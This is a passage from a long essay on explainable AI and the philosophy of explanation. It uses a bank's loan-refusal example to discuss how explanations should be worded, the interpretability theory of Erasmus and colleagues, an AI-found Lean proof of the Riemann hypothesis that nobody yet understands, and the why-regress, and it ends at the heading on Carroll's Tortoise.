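How an explanation words a single fact can also matter. A bank might tell a customer to raise her credit score "from 3.4 to 4.6" or "from bad to good". Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, expected people to find the second easier. Their drink-driving experiment comparing counterfactual with causal explanations also tested this. The system used two categorical features (gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty) and three continuous ones (units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time). Participants judged 40 cases with feedback, then 40 without it. Between the two sets, they improved on the categorical features but not on the continuous ones.

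People seem to learn about categorical features more easily. Warren and colleagues conclude that people also understand explanations more readily when they refer to such features, but this is stronger than their results support, because the difference did not depend on the type of explanation or on whether people had one at all. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. In the materials, drinking time took 60 values, weight took 36 and gender took two, and people tended to do better when there were fewer values.

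*Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024) extends a 2023 conference paper that reported a second experiment. In that experiment, people were more accurate when the researchers had turned continuous features into categories, which is better evidence for rewording them. *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* (Warren, Smyth and Keane) also proposes building counterfactuals with categorical features.

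But a category is less precise than a number. If the bank tells A that she needs an "excellent" payment record instead of a "good" one, she will understand the advice but not know whether 93 per cent is enough. Adding the threshold, as in "excellent (96 per cent or more)", would solve this in a few words.

### Sentences, lists and charts

In pilot studies for the alien experiments, Narayanan and colleagues found that people followed rules more easily in a list than in paragraphs. Printing the conditions in one colour and the conclusions in another also helped. These were informal trials to settle the design of the main experiment, so they are weaker evidence than its results.

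Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert (2021) compared charts with text on experts and lay users. The lay users preferred the charts but did significantly worse with them. Adding text to the charts improved their understanding. So if the bank sends A her ICE curve, it should add a sentence saying what the curve shows, for instance that her score would be highest with three loans and that she would pass with two, three or four.

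### Do people want simple explanations?

Lombrozo's participants often preferred one disease to two, which suggests that people prefer simpler explanations. But they were choosing between rival causes of a few symptoms, so the result may not apply to every event. Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer (2020) found that people expect more complex events to have more complex explanations. A short letter may satisfy A if one loan made the difference, but seem evasive to someone whose application failed for a dozen reasons.

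Warren and colleagues mention a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactual explanations with three or four feature changes, although designers often assume that fewer changes are better. What people like can differ from what helps them, but there is some evidence that fuller explanations do help. Lage and colleagues cite Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied how much of the truth they told people about a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked.

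Extra detail can also persuade people more than it should. Adrian Bussone and colleagues (2015) studied systems that advise clinicians and found that overly detailed explanations increased the clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered their trust.

The experiments with aliens and flats used rules and formulas of a few lines, but a chatbot can now produce fluent prose of any length. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models, with shorter or longer explanations. The longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even though the answers were no more accurate. A bank that had a chatbot write its letters and kept the version applicants found most convincing could easily send one that was too long.

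## Making a correct explanation easier to follow

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network, which also turns A down. When she asks why, the bank sends her every parameter and every step of the calculation. This information is all true and shows how the network reached her score, but she can't follow it. The bank needs to turn the explanation it already has into one she can understand, not find a different reason for refusing her. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) call this interpretation in *What is Interpretability?*.

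Erasmus and colleagues begin their theory with the claim that complex systems are just as explainable as simple ones, although explanations of them are harder to understand. This contradicts a common opinion in computer science that a system becomes less explainable as it becomes more accurate, because accuracy often requires complexity.

### Four models of explanation

To show that networks are explainable, Erasmus and colleagues take four models of explanation from the philosophy of science:

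- *Deductive-nomological.* Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) thought that to explain something is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one law of nature. A steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it, and magnets attract all ferrous metals.
- *Inductive-statistical.* Hempel (1965) added this model for events that laws make probable but not certain. A patient's mutated BRCA1 gene, together with the statistics on people who have the mutation, may explain why she has breast cancer.
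- *Causal-mechanical.* Wesley Salmon (1984) thought that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets an inverted copy of itself.
- *New mechanist.* Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000), among others, explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts and activities that regularly produce it, as biologists do when they describe how a cell makes proteins.

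Erasmus and colleagues apply all four to a neural network that assesses breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. The network has 18 layers and classifies each image as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. In a clinical test, it agreed with expert radiologists 90 per cent of the time.

A deductive-nomological explanation of one result begins with the numbers that represent the image, the network's layout and the weight of every connection. One can calculate the network's output from these, and it might be 5 per cent for fatty, 10 for scattered, 25 for heterogeneous and 60 for dense. The final premise is the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable category. It follows that the network classifies this image as dense. The weights and the rule serve as the laws, and the image supplies the particular facts.

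The inductive-statistical model instead explains why the network is usually right, using the training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms that the network learned from. A causal-mechanical explanation traces signals from layer to layer. A new mechanist can choose how much detail to give, from the network's overall inputs and outputs down to the computer's circuits.

### What complexity does to an explanation

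The theory's central claim is the *indefeasibility thesis*, which holds that an explanation made more complex is still an explanation. Deductions are the clearest example. Suppose that x follows from a law L and some facts E. If someone replaces L with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail L, the argument is longer and most people will like it less, but it is still a valid deduction of x from laws and facts.

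The other models work in a similar way. Extra statistical facts may raise or lower the probability of an event, but the kind of inference stays the same, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. If someone explains that some salt dissolved because all salt dissolves in water, and adds that a witch had hexed it, the irrelevant premise makes the explanation worse, but the deduction still works. The explanation would fail if they claimed that only hexed salt dissolves, because that is false.

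Complexity can defeat understanding, however, because understanding depends on the reader as well as on the explanation.

The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't imply that complex explanations are good. Even the bank's unreadable printout counts as an explanation. Some philosophers still reject the thesis. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, points out that Erasmus and colleagues left out Philip Kitcher's unificationist model, on which theories explain by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws do this for planets, projectiles and tides. The breast-tissue network needs a huge number of premises, but its conclusions are all about mammograms. Prasetya argues that, on Kitcher's model, complexity makes something less explanatory and the network is not explainable.

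Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation that unifies very little is still an explanation, though a poor one. This reply works only if a little unification is enough, and Kitcher's model sets no clear minimum. Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, doubts that even the original four models fit neural networks. Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights describes one particular network. Hempel also designed the statistical model to explain individual events, not a network's accuracy. The signals that pass between nodes are numbers, so Páez thinks calling them causes is only an analogy. He also argues that nobody can verify which parameters a deep network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well.

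The last objection is the weakest, because the company that runs the network can look up its actual settings even if others might work equally well. The objection about laws is stronger, and Erasmus and colleagues probably do stretch Hempel's model. But the network's output follows from its weights and inputs, however many weights there are and whether or not they count as laws. That is enough to support the indefeasibility thesis, at least for deductions.

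Without laws or physical causes, the deduction looks more like mathematics than like an explanation in physics. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the related argument that most philosophical accounts of explaining these systems borrow theories of scientific explanation and neglect the models' mathematical nature.

### Turning one explanation into another

An interpretation relates two explanations, so it must also show how the easier one connects to the original. Without that connection, A might understand the easier explanation and still learn nothing about her refusal.

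A *total* interpretation changes the explanans, the explanandum and the reasoning that links them, while a *partial* interpretation leaves at least one of these unchanged. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation that mentions a variable v throughout. Someone who looks up what v stands for can replace it everywhere with "radiologically white tissue", which also changes the wording of the explanandum. If the bank replaces its printout with "+5 for payments and −3 for loans", the interpretation is partial, because the explanans changes but the explanandum is still A's score. Another kind of partial interpretation keeps both and looks for a shorter deduction from the explanans to the explanandum.

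An interpretation is *local* if the new explanation covers only some of the results the old one covered, and *global* if it covers them all. Newton's law of gravitation gives the attraction between every pair of planets. A version restricted to the Earth is simpler, but gives only the attraction between the Earth and each other planet.

Finally, an interpretation is *approximate* if the new explanation uses a model that gives similar outputs to the original, and *isomorphic* if it uses a model with the same structure in a more familiar form. Isomorphism doesn't guarantee understanding, since someone can understand an English sentence but not its exact Finnish translation. For the same reason, translating an explanation into a form its audience knows can be very useful.

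An explanation can be of more than one of these kinds. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, so its explanations are both local and approximate.

#### The cost of a local explanation

Erasmus and colleagues illustrate local interpretation with a network that has learned the absolute value function, h(x) = |x|, which gives a number's size without its sign. For positive inputs this is the same as f(x) = x, so one can explain those outputs by the simpler rule that the network returns its input.

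| Input x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output, h(x) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Simpler rule, f(x) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The simpler rule is exactly right for positive numbers but wrong for every negative number. As the input goes from 3 down to −3, the output falls to 0 and then climbs back to 3, whereas someone who knows only the simpler rule would expect it to keep falling. They need to know that the rule applies only to positive inputs, and people can easily leave out this restriction when they pass an explanation on.

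The bank's original formula can be similarly simplified to "Each extra loan lowers your score." This is true of everyone who has at least three loans, but a friend of A's with one loan would gain three points from a second.

#### The cost of an approximation

To interpret a whole network, researchers often train a decision tree to copy it, a technique called distillation. They feed the network many inputs, record its outputs, and train the tree on the pairs. They can generate as many pairs as they like, and a big enough tree can match the network as closely as they want. But as Erasmus and colleagues note, citing Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton (2017), trees that copy useful networks tend to be very large.

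This is because an ordinary decision tree gives the same answer to every case that reaches the same end point. It can therefore only approximate a slope with steps, and it needs many small steps to do so closely.

Even the bank's short formula needs a large tree. To give the exact score for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and every number of loans from one to six, a tree needs 606 end points, one for each combination. If the bank accepts errors of up to two points, it can group the percentages into bands of nine, and the tree needs only 72 end points. But everyone with five loans and a payment record between 90 and 98 per cent then gets the same score, 43. A's real score is 41 and B's is 44, so B fails according to the tree, although the bank accepted him. The short table of payment records needed to pass avoids this problem because it doesn't give scores.

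The bank can make the tree smaller and less accurate, or larger and harder to read. Erasmus and colleagues observe that once the tree is accurate enough, approximating the network no longer makes it easier to understand, except perhaps because people find trees more familiar than networks. That advantage is probably small for a tree with 606 end points.

### When an explanation gives no understanding

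Many philosophers would not call the bank's printout an explanation. Van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein think that an account of explanation must include the context in which someone asks for one, and Angela Potochnik thinks that an explanation must suit its audience. A stronger view is that an explanation fails as an explanation if it gives its audience no understanding. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since people would be reluctant to say that a teacher had explained a lesson if nobody in the class understood it.

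Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can consider the audience when choosing an explanation without making the audience part of the definition. They also note that their opponents accept the same basic structure of explanans and explanandum, and so could adopt the theory of interpretation with some additions.

Their third reply is that most recent accounts of understanding require a person to have an explanation and also to meet some further condition, such as grasping it. So a person who understands something can explain it, but people can also explain things they don't yet understand, which is a normal part of learning.

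An opponent could answer that a student in this position has only a set of true statements, which will become an explanation when she grasps them. This dispute is mostly about the word "explanation", and on either view the bank still owes A something. But if the bank distinguishes explanation from understanding, as Räz's definition does, it can see that it has the facts and must present them differently.

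Páez would prefer to drop the word "explanation", though he thinks the label is largely irrelevant. He recommends that researchers aim for "understandable AI" and judge their methods by whether people can then use a system successfully, for example by predicting what it would do in other circumstances or by fixing it. He also thinks that a simplified copy of a model need only be "true enough". This is reasonable for many purposes, but the tree that was wrong by one point about B shows that someone has to decide how accurate the copy must be for different users.

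The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether AI systems need to be interpretable at all. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her argument in *Against Interpretability*. The term "interpretability" is unclear, and people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness, which they might achieve in another way. Krishnan also argues that an account of what caused an output may not justify it, just as a person who describes her neurons firing has not given her reasons for an answer.

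Erasmus and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to reach these goals, but they see no reason to give up on defining the terms, particularly when so many people confuse them. Krishnan's argument is convincing for an auditor, who can compare the bank's decisions across groups without understanding the network, but less so for A, who wants to contest a single decision. Krishnan does not claim that her case for abandoning the concept is decisive.

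### A correct proof that nobody understands

In November 2026, mathematicians faced the difference between explanation and understanding on a very large scale. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If it is true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

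On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it came without a paper.

The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement and not a similar one, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Breitner, who wrote one of these programs, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people use more than one in the hope that they don't share the same bug. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate set of checks that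 found no errors. It also covers a shortened proof of 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November.

None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. Alpöge said he had released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but mathematicians couldn't say how it works as a whole. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

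The shortened proof is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but at 50 lines to a page it would still fill about 1,500 pages of code. It is a much better place to start, though readers can't tell from its length alone which steps matter.

Buzzard's remark could mean that the proof contains the reason the theorem is true but nobody has found it yet, or that the proof contains no such reason. Even a short, correct proof may not explain why its result is true. For example, one can prove that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is a square number by adding the numbers to get 16. Another proof is to draw a four-by-four square of dots and divide it into one corner dot and three L-shaped layers of 3, 5 and 7 dots. Both proofs are correct and easy to follow, but only the drawing shows why the pattern continues. Each new odd number adds another layer, so the total is always a square.

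If the indefeasibility thesis is right, the length of Alpöge's proof is no evidence that it fails to explain its result. The proof's correctness doesn't show that it explains the result either, so mathematicians will have to identify its main ideas to find out.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take a position close to that of philosophers who want explanations to give understanding. They argue that mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs as things people can understand and share. Someone who follows such a proof can check it herself instead of taking another person's word. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean checks doesn't have this advantage. That is a reason to want a more readable proof, but it doesn't show that this one isn't a proof.

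The mathematician Terence Tao had already argued, in a summer 2026 lecture, that his field should care less about being first to prove something and more about digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result should eventually receive "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Rubinstein has begun this work for the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of several AI systems. His guide to the proof, in the style of classical number theory, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers, but that inequality depends on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. A reader who works through it can understand how the Riemann hypothesis follows from those thirteen statements, but still has to rely on the Lean code to know that the hypothesis is true.

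## Deciding whether the reasons given need reasons of their own

A reader of Rubinstein's guide can ask why its thirteen unproved hypotheses are true, and A can question the bank's reasons in the same way. If the bank says that having five loans lowered her score, she can ask why five loans lower anybody's score. If it says that borrowers with many loans have defaulted more often, she can ask why they did. This series of questions is called the *why-regress*, and it arises because one can ask "why?" about almost any answer to a why-question. The bank has to decide where to stop explaining. Philosophers have had to deal with a more drastic worry, that the regress makes explanation impossible.

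### The argument that nothing is ever explained

The argument has two premises:

- Only something that a person understands can explain anything else to her.
- A person comes to understand something only when something else explains it.

Suppose the bank tells A that it refused her because she has five loans. For this explanation to work, she must understand why five loans count against her, which takes another explanation that she must also understand. If the series stops, she doesn't understand the last reason, so neither it nor anything that rests on it explains anything. If the series circles back to an earlier reason, she must understand that reason before she can understand it. If it never ends, she must get through infinitely many explanations before the first one works. In each case, she never understands why the bank refused her, and the same argument applies to everything else that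 anyone has tried to explain.

The premise that only what is understood can explain sounds reasonable if "understood" means that the listener can follow the explanation. A child who hears that gravity causes the tides hasn't learned much if she has no idea what gravity is. She can't follow the answer, which is a different problem from not knowing why gravity exists.

Peter Lipton (the philosopher, not the computer scientist) rejects this premise. In his example, from *What Good Is an Explanation?*, someone asks why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. The answer is that the Moon takes exactly as long to spin once on its axis as to travel once around the Earth, about 27 days. One can then ask why the two periods are equal. That is an excellent question, but a different one, and a person who can't answer it still understands why we only ever see one side. (The Earth's gravity stretches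 the Moon slightly, and its pull on the bulges slowed the Moon's spin until it matched the orbit.)

Lipton concludes that the why-regress, in which each explanation can be met with another "why?", is benign. An explanation can help people understand something without itself being understood, because understanding is not like a substance that flows from the explanation into the thing explained.

### When an infinite series does harm

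An infinite series is harmless in itself. Every whole number has a successor, and if a statement is true, it is also true that it is true, and so on forever. Philosophers call a regress *vicious* when it stops a theory from doing what it is meant to do or makes the theory impossible to believe.

An endless series of reasons is most clearly a problem when each step has to wait for the next. Suppose a bank rules that no approval takes effect until another employee has approved it. The first approval of a loan needs a second, the second needs a third, and the bank never lends anything. Now suppose that customers may appeal against any decision, including a decision on an appeal. This series could also go on forever, but the first decision takes effect without waiting for the rest. The series of "why" questions resembles the approval rule if a reason has to be understood before it can explain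 anything, and the right of appeal if it doesn't.

A regress can also refute a theory by implying something known to be false. If every chicken hatched from an egg laid by an earlier chicken, there must always have been chickens, but the Earth has not always existed.

In other cases each step succeeds, but the series leaves a more general question unanswered. In 1697 Leibniz imagined a book on geometry that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. The earlier copy explains why the present one has the text it has, but no number of copies explains why there are any such books at all, or why they have this text and not another. The bank could make the same mistake by explaining this year's pass mark by last year's, and last year's by the year before. A would learn why the mark is 44 this year, but not why the bank has a pass mark.

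### What understanding would have to be

If an unexplained reason can still explain, any account of understanding that rules this out must be wrong. Lipton tests five accounts in this way, and his table gives these verdicts:

| Account | To understand a fact is to... | Can an unexplained reason explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | have a good reason to believe it | No |
| Familiarity | relate it to something familiar | No |
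| Unification | see how it fits into a pattern with other facts | Maybe |
| Necessity | see that it had to happen | No |
| Causation | know something about its causes | Yes |

The reason account equates understanding with having reasons for belief. It fails because a premise supports a conclusion only if one has some reason to believe the premise, so on this account an explanation would need an explanation of its own. Lipton is cautious about this objection because it holds only on one sense of "reason". A plainer defect is that you can have an excellent reason to believe something without knowing why it happened, as when an honest expert tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented.

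If only familiar things can explain, as the familiarity account holds, and people understand whatever is familiar, then nothing they don't understand can explain anything. The Moon poses another problem for this account. Most people find nothing odd in seeing only one side of it, perhaps because they wrongly assume that it doesn't spin, so the explanation makes the Moon stranger to them.

On the unification account, explaining a fact means fitting it into a wider pattern. The account allows a pattern to explain a fact without being explained itself, unless the pattern must also fit into a still wider one.

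Lipton's table lists the necessity account as failing the test, but in the text he just calls the matter "less clear" and says the account fails if only necessary facts can make other facts necessary. The text is closer to the truth. Under the bank's formula, anyone with five loans and 90 per cent of payments on time must score 41. A didn't have to have five loans, and the bank didn't have to use this formula, but she can see that her score had to follow from them. An account that requires only this kind of necessity passes the test.

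The causal account passes this test easily, because one can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. Lipton prefers this account but admits that it doesn't cover everything. If someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air so that they tumble, then at any moment more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only two, up or down. This explanation is geometric rather than causal, but it also passes the test, since it explains the pattern to people who don't know why space has three dimensions. The why-regress is therefore harmless even when an explanation isn't causal, which matters here because A's explanation is arithmetic.

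### Does the series have to end somewhere?

Lipton's reply shows that A can understand her refusal without reaching the end of the series. It leaves open whether there is an end.

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle thought that some premises had to be known without demonstration, a kind of proof that also gives the cause of what it proves. Some of his opponents held that knowledge is impossible. They argued that if every premise needs a demonstration, the series never ends and nobody can get through it, and that if the series does end, nobody knows the first premises, because nobody can demonstrate them. Everything that follows would then be known only, in one translation, "on the supposition that they are the case". Other opponents thought that everything could be demonstrated, because demonstrations could run in a circle.

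Aristotle rejects the second group's circular proofs. If A proves B and B proves A, this shows only that if A is true, A is true, and one can prove anything that way. A demonstration must also start from something prior to its conclusion and better known, and nothing can be prior to itself. He agrees with the sceptics that nobody can get through an infinite series, but he denies that demonstration is the only source of knowledge. People know some first premises without demonstration, including definitions such as the arithmetician's definition of a unit as indivisible in quantity.

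So Aristotle rejects the premise that understanding comes only from explanation. He keeps a strong form of the other premise, since he argues that we must know first principles better than anything we derive from them. He compares this to love, where whatever causes us to love a thing is dearer to us than the thing itself. This view is very close to the picture of understanding as a substance, and it is why Aristotle, unlike Lipton, needs a foundation.

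His requirement makes more sense for proof than for explanation. Lipton describes coming home to find a teddy bear torn open and its stuffing all over the living room. He infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's misbehaviour explains the mess, which is also the only direct evidence of it. The explanation is less certain than the mess, but it is still a good explanation.

Lipton later came to doubt that understanding requires an explanation. Khalifa discusses Lipton's examples in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, including one from Galileo. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one would slow it down, but the pair would also have to fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they weigh more. This shows that weight can't determine how fast things fall, but not what does. Khalifa accepts that people can gain some understanding this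 way, but argues that each of Lipton's examples has a correct explanation that would provide more. If he is right, a series of explanations might end in something a person understands without an explanation, and she could still understand it better by asking for one.

Aristotle's first principles suit arithmetic better than lending, because nobody could see that three is the ideal number of loans just from understanding what a loan is.

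Karl Popper, in "The Aim of Science" (1957), denied that there are ultimate explanations. He thought that scientists could always explain a theory further with a more general one, and he rejected explanations by a thing's essence because they are supposed to need no further explanation. His main example is Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory explains why the law is nearly right, and also corrects it, because gravity grows slightly stronger as a body gets closer to the Earth. Lipton is right that Galileo's law could explain things before anyone had explained the law, but asking why it held revealed that it was only approximately true.

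Michael Friedman (1974) argued that a scientific explanation can rest on something unexplained and still be worthwhile, if it leaves fewer facts unexplained than before. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains how their pressure changes with volume, how fast they diffuse and several other regularities. People once had to accept each of these separately, but now they need only accept the theory. The bank's formula does the same on a small scale. A could memorise six separate penalties for one to six loans, but if she learns the single rule that produces them, she has only the rule left to explain.

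Facts are hard to count, however, because one can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman tried to rule this out by defining an independent fact, but Philip Kitcher argued in 1976 that the definition failed. In Kitcher's own unificationist model, explanation instead reduces the number of *types* of fact that people have to accept without a reason.

Other philosophers think every fact has a reason, a view known as the *principle of sufficient reason*, which Leibniz made famous. Alexander Pruss, who defended the principle in 2006, argues that without it we could not trust our senses. If things could happen for no reason, our experiences might too, and we could not even call this unlikely, because an event with no reason has no definite probability.

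Peter van Inwagen objects that the principle of sufficient reason implies that nothing could have been otherwise. He combines all the facts that could have been otherwise into one large fact, which the principle says must have a reason. If that reason could itself have been otherwise, it is part of the large fact and has to explain itself. If it could not, and if a sufficient reason guarantees what it explains, then the facts it explains could not have been otherwise either. Pruss replies that a reason can explain something without guaranteeing it. This is plausible for many ordinary explanations, though it makes the word "sufficient" misleading.

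Even if the principle is true, it doesn't support the argument that nothing is ever explained. Every fact could have an explanation, and a person could still understand her refusal long before she had heard the rest. Richard Swinburne, in *The Existence of God*, uses the term "completist fallacy" for the idea that a cause can't explain an effect unless something explains the cause. He rejects this idea despite his interest in ultimate questions, and goes on to argue that God is the best place for explanation to stop.

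### Where people stop asking

These arguments allow the bank to stop giving reasons at some point, but they don't settle where. Children are a natural source of evidence, since they have a reputation for asking "why" endlessly. Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (2009) tested whether children care about the answers. According to Live Science, the researchers first studied more than 580 transcripts of six children aged two to four talking to people at home, which contained over 3,100 questions about how or why things happen. The children got an explanation about 37 per cent of the time. They were more than twice as likely to repeat the question when they didn't get one, and more than four times as likely to ask a follow-up when they did.

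In the second study, adults presented 42 children aged three to five with puzzling things, such as a story about a child who pours orange juice on his cereal. If a child asked why he did that, the adult might explain that he thought the jug contained milk, or might say only "I like to put milk on my cereal." The children repeated their question more than 20 per cent of the time after an answer that explained nothing, and 1 per cent of the time after an explanation. They also agreed, nodded or said "oh" more than twice as often after an explanation. The samples were small, and six talkative children can't represent all children. But *Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations* (Frazier, Gelman and Wellman, 2016) again found that children, this time 69 four- and five-year-olds, were dissatisfied with answers that explained nothing.

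Even preschoolers seem to treat an explanation as settling one question and raising others, much as Lipton would expect. Adults may do the same. In *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo had 171 adults read answers to why-questions from a general-knowledge book, rate how satisfying each was, and say how curious they were about several follow-up questions. The more an answer satisfied people, the more curious they were about these questions. The association was modest and remained when the researchers controlled for people's interest in and knowledge of the topic, but it doesn't show that satisfaction causes curiosity.

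Liquin and Lombrozo contrast this with the 2009 study, in which explanations seemed to halt children's questions. The two findings mostly don't conflict, because the children stopped repeating their questions but the transcripts show that they asked more new ones.

#### What makes an explanation seem complete

Joanna Korman and Sangeet Khemlani think people judge how complete an explanation is by looking for gaps between causes and effects. On their theory, a person who hears an explanation builds a mental model, a small simulation of what happened. "Being outside made you breathe in pollen, and the pollen made you sneeze" fits into one model. If an explanation leaves a link unspecified, the person has to keep several models in mind, and the explanation seems less complete.

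Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an unfamiliar event, such as why an invented factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. They rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). There were 51 participants in the first experiment and 50 in the second, which left out the explanations with a single link. The average ratings were:

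| Explanation of C | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not tested |

People rated the chain highest in both experiments, although nothing in it explains A. The differences are small, however, and one of them may have a simpler reason. If A causes both B and C, then B has nothing to do with why C happened, and a strict teacher might take off marks for irrelevance. The low rating for "A causes C" also went against the theory, since that explanation needs only one model.

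Across four experiments in Korman and Khemlani's *New theory on explanatory completeness* (2020), people preferred explanations that fitted into one model, both when asked about completeness directly and when the task only implied it. The later experiments included explanations with an obvious gap, such as "A causes X and B causes C".

If this is right, people mind a missing link in the middle of a chain more than an unexplained beginning, which helps explain why the why-regress bothers so few people outside philosophy. But it also means that how complete an explanation feels is a poor guide for the bank. "You have five loans, which suggests a higher risk, which lowers your score" is a neat chain, but it leaves out A's payment record, which she could also have improved to pass. An answer that mentions both the loans and the payment record has the structure that people rated lower.

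#### Where experts stop

Scientists also stop explaining at some point, and the new mechanists Machamer, Darden and Craver describe how. Scientists can explain each part of a mechanism by a smaller mechanism inside it, but the description eventually "bottoms out" in parts that researchers in the field treat as unproblematic. A neuroscientist who explains how a nerve cell fires may stop at the movement of charged atoms through the cell's membrane and leave the structure of the atoms to physicists. Researchers in other fields stop at other points because they have other interests.

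Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, say that you have answered a why-question about an algorithm "when you can no longer keep asking why". Taken literally, this standard is almost never met, because even a reader with the bank's full formula can ask why it contains a three. They may mean that the person has no further questions, but people also stop asking because they are tired, in a hurry or intimidated, and the experiments suggest that a good explanation can make them ask more. A smooth but misleading letter might stop A from asking questions more effectively than an honest one. Gilpin and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that relying on people's evaluations can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

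They also call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This is a better standard for the bank because it doesn't depend on anyone's patience, and the formula meets it perfectly. But the standard still doesn't cover A's question about the three, which is about why the bank uses the formula.

Machamer and his colleagues are more helpful because they tie the stopping point to what people want to know. But their account describes where researchers do stop, and a whole field can stop too soon.

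### When to go one step further

A workable rule is to give the next reason if it would change what the person believes or does. Nearly any answer changes some belief, so the rule has to count only beliefs that bear on the person's purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to get a loan or contest the refusal.

Suppose the bank has told her only that her five loans lowered her score. She will next ask why. If the bank replies that the model subtracts points for every loan above or below three, she learns that she should pay off one, two or three loans and no more. The bank should certainly explain this, because otherwise she might pay off four and fail again with the same 41 points.

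She may then ask why three is the ideal number. If the bank based its formula on the repayment records of thousands of borrowers with every number of loans, the answer probably won't affect her plans, though it may persuade her that the rule is not arbitrary. But suppose the bank worked out the formula from the same past applicants it uses for comparison. Those applicants all had either two loans or four, so their records can't show that three is best or how risky five is. As with Galileo's law, asking why the rule holds has then revealed that it may not hold, which gives A a strong reason to contest the decision and the bank's developers a reason to change the model.

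If she then asks why heavily indebted people default more often, the bank might say that these borrowers have less to spare when their income falls. That won't help her to pass or to appeal, so the bank can leave it out unless she asks. But a regulator who wants to know how the model would perform in a recession should ask this question.

The rule can leave people wanting more. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh note in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* that people make better choices when they get only the information they need. But they also found that leaving out causal information people expected to see lowered their trust. The bank could give the short answer and offer the next reason to anyone who wants it.

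A harder problem is that A can't tell whether an answer would matter to her until she has heard it. So the bank has to apply the rule on her behalf, and it has an interest in stopping just before the reason that would help her appeal. If nobody at the bank knows why the formula contains a three, the bank should tell her so, because she might well contest a refusal that it can't justify.

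## Deciding whether the explanation needs an interpretation

Suppose the bank's letter to A says only "Shapley value, L: −3". Peter Lipton's reply to the why-regress means that a person can use a premise without knowing why it is true, so A could use this figure without knowing why having five loans counts against anybody. But she does need to understand what the figure means, and for that she has to know that L stands for her number of loans and that the bank is comparing her with the average past applicant.

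The bank could send her a note on how to read the letter. She would have to understand the note too, and might need another note to do so. If people had to interpret every explanation before they could understand it, this *regress of interpretations* would never end. The argument goes like this:

- An explanation helps only someone who understands it.
- Nobody understands anything without an explanation of it.
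- So every explanation needs another explanation before it can help anyone.

The first premise is hard to deny if "understands" means only that the person grasps what the explanation means. The second needs testing, because children learn their first words before they know any language in which an adult could explain those words to them. The second premise seems plausible because people mostly think about understanding when they lack it, and an explanation is then the usual remedy.

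### Carroll's Tortoise

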